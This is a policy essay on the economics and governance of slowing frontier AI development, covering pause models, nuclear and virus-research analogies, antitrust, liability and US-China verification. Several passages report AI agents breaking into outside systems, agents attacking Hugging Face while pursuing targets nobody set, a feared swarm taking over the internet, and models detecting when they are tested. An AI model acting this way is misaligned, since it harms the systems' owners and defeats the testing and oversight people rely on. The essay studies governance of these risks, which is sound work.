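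Rules also cause harm outside the area they target. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. An AI rule that discouraged medical research to the same degree would cause deaths, and nobody would know who had died because of it.

### How much danger is growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should stop using an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, as Houlden (2024) explains in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, the economy grows fast while the AI is on, but there is a fixed yearly risk of extinction. Switching the AI off ends both the fast growth and the risk. According to notes from Markus Academy (2023) on a lecture by Jones, a planner chooses how long to run the AI by weighing the chance of survival against the value of what people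 consume.

Suppose the AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it. If each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a 33% risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is today, the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4.4% risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that when extra consumption loses value quickly, a planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Jones's planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces deaths, as Bostrom notes, because longer lives don't lose value as people get richer.

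In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that spreads through the economy while society learns how harmful it is. It is usually best to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, once people know more. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because a more capable system can do more harm. Companies left alone don't take all of that harm into account. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Their argument supports delaying the use of AI more than its development, and delaying use offers little protection against a model that escapes before release.

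Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slower progress can make a catastrophe more likely. In their main model, the yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is. Suppose the world is in a dangerous stage with a 1% yearly risk and takes 20 years to reach a safer one. The total risk over those 20 years is 18%. At half the speed, the stage lasts 40 years and the total risk is 33%. If there is no safer stage to reach, a catastrophe eventually happens at any speed.

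They expect a safer stage because richer societies can give up more consumption for safety. In one of their examples, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

This is a good argument against slowing all technology, but a weak one against rules on frontier AI. A rule can hold back a dangerous model while vaccines and safety research continue to advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies, since in their model stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer. They also assume that governments regulate as well as they can, which is hard to reconcile with the US government's record.

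Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results for transition risk are less favourable to speed. If each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever people develop it, faster development doesn't change the total risk. If developing several at once is more dangerous than developing them in turn, faster development adds risk. In their 2025 revision, they conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), though, transition risk can limit this rate.

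### Does a pause store up a sudden jump?

Companies could keep buying chips and improving their algorithms during a pause in training. Bostrom warns that they might leap ahead when the pause ended, and that people would have had less chance to learn from weaker systems.

Gan's equations show roughly how large the jump would be. Computing power in the scenario doubles every six months, and a takeoff that starts now takes 18 months. A laboratory that stopped capability research for a year, then resumed it with the usual half of its much larger stock of chips, would complete the takeoff in about 11 months. The pause would delay the end of the takeoff by only about five months, and the most dangerous stretch would go by faster.

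The computing power accumulated during a pause could also make development safer. Gan shows that after a year, a laboratory can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves much more for safety research. But the laboratory would have to keep to the old pace while competition pushed it to go faster. The objection is therefore strongest against a pause that ends on a fixed date with no limit on speed afterwards. It is weak against short pauses, because computing power that doubles every six months grows by only about 5% during a two-week halt like OpenAI's in 2026.

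### Why are there only nine nuclear states?

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared that ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than 60 years later, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, commits members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and lets international inspectors check their nuclear materials.

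The gap between the forecast and the outcome doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and he wanted a nuclear test ban, so he had a reason to stress the worst case. Many countries that could have built a bomb also had other reasons not to. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s as the cost and doubts about its military value grew. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop, and could threaten to withdraw support that both needed. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium is also slow, expensive and hard to hide.

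The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped by making each member more confident that its neighbours weren't building a bomb. But three of the countries that most wanted one, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined, so comparing members with non-members exaggerates the treaty's effect.

A restriction can delay a weapon without preventing it. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years, but the deal then collapsed, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs but lost its motive to keep them as the threats on its borders receded and apartheid neared its end, and it dismantled them around 1990. Delaying a weapon can therefore prevent it if the government stops wanting it in the meantime. Such a loss of interest is less likely with AI, because companies and armies have more uses for it as it improves.

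### A pause on dangerous virus research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities, and the most controversial ones make a virus deadlier or easier to spread. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause initially affected 21 projects, about half of which soon received exemptions. It lasted until December 2017.

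Officials used the funding pause to commission a long study of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board recommended a new review system. When funding resumed, a government panel had to examine any proposal likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen before the health department could fund it.

Over the next five years, the new system's panel reviewed only a handful of projects, and in early 2023 the advisory board said the definition of what needed review was too narrow. The government published a broader policy in May 2024. A year later, before the policy had been tested, President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to replace the policy.

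The first pause led to a review process that continued after it ended, but nobody has shown that the remaining experiments became safer. Neither the pause nor the review covered private or foreign laboratories that didn't use federal money. A pause on AI training could also end without a proven gain in safety if it mainly produced a committee that reviewed few of the dangerous models.

### What have AI rules changed so far?

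The clearest effect of regulation is on disclosure. For example, OpenAI summarizes its training data for the EU. The effect of California's law is less certain, because the leading companies already published safety frameworks.

Most of the evidence on testing and release comes from companies' own policies, such as those behind Anthropic's filters against biological weapons and OpenAI's decisions to delay GPT-6 Astra and withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody can observe what either company would have done without its policy, and there are too few frontier developers for a good comparison between those a law covers and those it doesn't.

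General progress in safety can't reduce risk much during a delay of a few weeks. At the 10% yearly rate in the earlier example, a 20% risk would fall only to 19.85% in the 27 days between OpenAI's announcement of the slowdown and GPT-6 Astra's release. The value of such a delay must come mainly from finding and fixing particular faults in the model.

Counting catastrophes won't settle the question soon either. If the yearly chance of one is 1%, there is a 90% chance that a decade will pass without any. A very good rule that halved the risk would raise that chance only to 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost as likely with a useless rule as with a very good one. Supporters could credit the rule and critics could say the danger was never real, but those ten years would be little evidence for either view.

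Smaller failures are more informative because they happen more often. AI agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026, which is often enough to compare the number from year to year. The comparison is useful only if companies report such incidents consistently, since a better reporting law could raise the count even if the danger is falling.

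## What would make safety rules harder to abandon?

Safety rules in other fields mostly lasted where keeping them required little sacrifice. The AI rules that would do most to prevent a catastrophe, such as limits on the speed of development, would require companies and governments to give up a lot. Proposals to make those rules last therefore try to give companies and governments more to lose by dropping them, or to make it harder to drop them in secret.

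### Promises that depend on rivals

In an assurance game, where companies race because they fear being overtaken, promises to hold back for as long as rivals do can end the race without a government. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. They called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards proved effective. Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that they proposed no enforcement, waiting period or role for government.

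A condition can also stop a promise from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and in 2025 nine of those ratifications were missing. If an AI pledge took effect only once every frontier developer had joined, any one of them could block it by refusing. If it required only the three or four leading developers to join, the others could catch up while it was in force.

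Conditional promises also require companies to know what their rivals are doing. Anthropic's clauses on competitors depend on evidence about other laboratories' private work, and the company expects that it often won't have that evidence. Such promises are therefore of little use unless someone trustworthy can inspect each company's work.

### Amodei changes his mind about slowing down

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody could enforce a deal with them. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for the industry to slow down.

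Amodei gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up the research behind its successors since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted as a devoted group, pursuing targets nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. He thought a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little because the models were too weak to show the relevant faults. Today's models do show them, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

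His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

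By November, Amodei wanted much more from regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessment, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to Parekh, an agency could block a company's internal training runs as well as its releases.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to ruin the company, though one morning's trading can't show how they would react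 to a year-long delay.

Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but he has changed his mind about slowing down. His two reasons explain why he now wants an agreement with China. Neither makes China more likely to accept one or makes cheating easier to detect. The main new development he cites on those problems is a White House step towards an incident hotline with China.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

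Besides testing the finished product, embedded evaluators would examine how a company trains its models, check that it follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Published reports aren't enough, as Amodei conceded. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

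Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators such as METR, which needed access to confidential information to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. So much of the evidence was redacted that the public had to take METR's word for the result.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators a company invites in can document a broken promise, but they can't order the company to keep it. They also depend on the company for access, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. A law could fix much of this by guaranteeing access and letting a regulator choose the evaluators. Even then, supervisors can be too timid, as they were at Silicon Valley Bank.

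### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

Antitrust law forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. This creates a problem for the second step of Amodei's plan, because an agreement that assures each company that its rivals will show restraint can look like a cartel.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make them. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying customers nationwide. They point out that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals the day he made them, and argue that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or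 an exemption.

Public support for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but a lawsuit based on it can still make company lawyers cautious about the next meeting.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for a waiver. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

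AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption has powerful opponents in the administration and Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants mandatory testing, said there was "no world" in which he would grant it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

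In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

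Antitrust guidance would probably be enough to let companies share test results or warn one another about a dangerous fault. It would help less with an agreement to limit the speed of development, which is much closer to what antitrust law forbids and matters most in Gan's model of racing laboratories. A law that orders every company to slow down avoids this problem because the companies don't have to agree on anything among themselves.

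Officials can also use antitrust law against companies that exceed the government's standards. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to cut emissions faster than the Trump administration wanted. It dropped the case in early 2020.

### Access to a large market

A government can require companies to follow safety rules in order to sell to its citizens. A company that abandons the rules then loses that market, whatever its rivals do. The EU's AI Act works this way, and because of it Anthropic plans to watermark the text of future Claude models.

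Companies can also threaten to leave. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model from the EU, citing the "unpredictable" behaviour of European regulators. The threat is stronger when customers badly want the product, so regulators may lose leverage as AI becomes more useful to the businesses they protect. Rules on what companies can sell also do little to constrain a model that is never sold. If the most dangerous systems are those AI companies use for their own research, a company could run them in America without offering them to European customers.

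### Liability and insurance

Anyone harmed by a product can sue, so liability doesn't depend on a regulator's enthusiasm, and a company can't get rid of it by rewriting a policy. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, and argues that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but doubts that liability alone would be enough.

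Owners have too little financial incentive to prevent disasters that would cause more damage than their company is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. The owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that removed the danger would prevent $100 billion of expected harm, but it would cost the owners at least $10 billion more than it saved them.

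Compulsory insurance can close part of that gap. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident will want to inspect the safeguards, and can charge careless companies more. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion either, and insurers prefer risks they can estimate from past claims. Standard American policy forms that took effect in January 2026 let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover.

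Nuclear accident insurance is a possible model. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if any of them has a serious accident, while federal law caps their total liability. A similar fund for AI would give each laboratory a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful. With a similar cap, the public would still bear the worst losses, those above the limit.

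### Rules that don't wait for a legislature

California's compute threshold stays the same unless the legislature acts. A statute could instead make updates automatic. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the law could cut the threshold to a sixth of its previous level every January unless the regulator found a reason not to. Opponents would then have to get the update blocked, whereas today they get their way if the legislature does nothing.

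A formula that automatically lowers the compute threshold can also go wrong by itself. If California's threshold were cut sixfold every year, after three years it would be about 5 × 10^23 operations, low enough to cover training runs that many start-ups can afford. Most of their models would be harmless by the standards of the time, and their complaints would give Congress a good reason to repeal the whole law.

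Amodei now prefers thresholds based on a model's capabilities over limits on computing power. A capability threshold rewards a company for making a model safer. But it relies on tests, and some models detect when they are being tested. A company about to cross a threshold also has a strong incentive to dispute the result.

A regulator needs money to run such tests, and a hostile legislature can cut its funding without repealing any rules. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 crisis, it tried to prevent this by having the bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. A year later, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half, and the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff. Independent funding protected the bureau from routine budget fights, but not from a president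 and Congress that both wanted it smaller.

Fees from industry could also fund a regulator. Drug companies pay for much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines, but the agency negotiates its review-time targets with those companies. An AI regulator that depended on fees from five or six laboratories would find it even harder to stay independent.

### Could the United States and China check on each other?

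States that wanted to verify each other's compliance with safety rules would probably start with chips. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that house them use enough electricity to be hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track this hardware, invest in ways to monitor it and keep its supply chain concentrated. It also suggests that rivals begin by telling each other where their major data centres are.

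Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both large training runs and dangerous research. The research is much harder to police. Inspectors can count chips, and could rerun a sample of a declared training run to see whether the results match, but developing a better algorithm may take only a few people and a modest cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check compliance with research limits, and warns that work on verification could also help people evade them.

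Even good monitoring might not keep an agreement in force for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause together, one six months behind the other. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If only the leader paused, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it would have less and less to copy.

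During a joint pause, each country is tempted to restart in secret but deterred by the prospect that the other will notice and restart in time. But both keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can make the same progress. After 24 months, the country that is behind would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The countries need more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks, and when that time falls to 6.9 months, the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's value to one of them.

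| Terms of the pause | How long both countries gain by keeping it |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a verified pause from 2035 to 2040. Under the basic terms, the pause would become unstable before the end of its second year. Limiting new chips as well as training would delay this, because growth in computing power shortens the time available to respond.

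Gan had to assume how much each country values the agreement, so the figures in months are illustrative, and the true ones could easily be lower. The model includes the expense of monitoring but omits the military risk of letting a rival inspect one's data centres, a risk that is one reason arms control is rare. Racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so the two countries might never start cooperating even when both would gain.

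Anthropic argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed if America keeps its lead in computing power. Gan's results give this some support. A follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But China may refuse an agreement that keeps it behind, as Japan eventually did with battleships.

In this model, a unilateral speed limit raises the worldwide risk if the follower keeps racing. The leader has to wait before it can use each new AI system for research, as Amodei's law would require. This lowers the risk from the leader's own AI, but the delay comes late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up to the leader with very capable systems of its own. Amodei would keep export controls in place partly to prevent this.

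Some preparation is worthwhile even if no agreement follows. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends using the existing dialogue with China to draft guidelines and prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, urged both governments to discuss loss of control that September, without expecting a treaty. An agreement between only the US and China would leave out most of the people at risk. The Toda Peace Institute wants the United Nations to start work on verification with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks.

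### Who defends a rule once it exists?

Voters support AI rules in principle. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. The survey took place a year before AI agents broke into outside systems, so support may be higher now. In November 2026, candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in states from Texas to Ohio, according to Parekh. But data centres affect electricity bills and neighbourhoods, which voters notice much more readily than a change to a testing requirement. Public opinion therefore protects safety rules better from outright repeal than from a quiet exemption.

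Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may defend it. In 2018 American power companies asked the Environmental Protection Agency to keep its limits on mercury because they had spent more than $18 billion on meeting them. The agency kept the limits, although it later withdrew the legal finding that justified them. A limit on how fast companies develop AI would slow them again with every new model, so past compliance would give them much less reason to defend it. They would have more reason to defend a rule that had made them build secure data centres, because most of the expense would be behind them, as it was for the power companies.

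Auditors would have a direct interest in rules that require audits. Illinois will create steady work for them from 2028, and Amodei has suggested that the government license private organisations to test models. Auditors would lobby to keep that work, but they might also defend audits that had become useless. They also have a reason to be lenient if the companies they audit choose and pay them. Insurers would be better allies where they have to pay for accidents, though they can leave the market.

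Staff and recruits have some influence too. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. This works while skilled researchers are scarce. If AI takes over most of their work, they will lose some of their power to insist on safety just as the models become more dangerous.

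### The case against making rules last

The same protections would also make a bad rule hard to remove. Amodei thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take. Anthropic supported disclosure laws first for that reason. The 10^26 threshold shows how quickly even a modest law can become outdated.

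Durable rules can also protect the companies that helped write them. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A limit on progress would keep the leaders ahead, and they could pay for tests and evaluators more easily than a small company could.

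Developers of open-weight models have the most to lose from safety rules. They often charge little or nothing, and they can't monitor how people use a model once it is public. A law that required constant monitoring would effectively ban their products and protect Anthropic and OpenAI from their cheapest competitors. The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition itself reduces AI risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

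Openness could slow a race. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, if all of them published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. But real companies publish late and keep their best work private, and published findings would help foreign rivals. Releasing weights also makes misuse harder to prevent. The incumbency objection is therefore a good reason to exempt small developers of ordinary models, but not to exempt any developer of a model that can help make a pathogen.

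Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It can include patching old software and stockpiling protective equipment. Such measures work against any developer's model, including a stolen or foreign one. Competition doesn't weaken them, because a country doesn't fall behind its rivals by protecting its hospitals from hackers. They are least effective against the danger that most worries supporters of a slowdown, an AI capable enough to get around defences prepared in advance. Resilience would reduce the harm from weak rules, but governments would still need to keep funding it in years when nothing happens.

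### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether a rule still makes sense. It also removes the main reason laws last, which is that repealing them takes effort. The American ban on many semi-automatic rifles, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. If an AI law needed renewal every three years and each renewal had an 80% chance of passing, the law would have only a 21% chance of lasting 24 years.

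A review clause is safer, as long as someone has the power to act on the result. Congress could permanently require basic duties such as testing models, reporting incidents and admitting inspectors, and let a regulator revise the thresholds and tests each year within limits set by law. Companies would still lobby the regulator, but if they succeeded one year, the public would lose one update instead of the whole statute.

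Expiry dates fit some other provisions better. A temporary halt is easier for companies to accept if they know when it will end, though it should end only once they have passed the necessary tests. Preemption of state laws could also expire, as it would under Obernolte and Trahan's draft. Companies that wanted to keep those laws blocked would then have to ask Congress to extend it.
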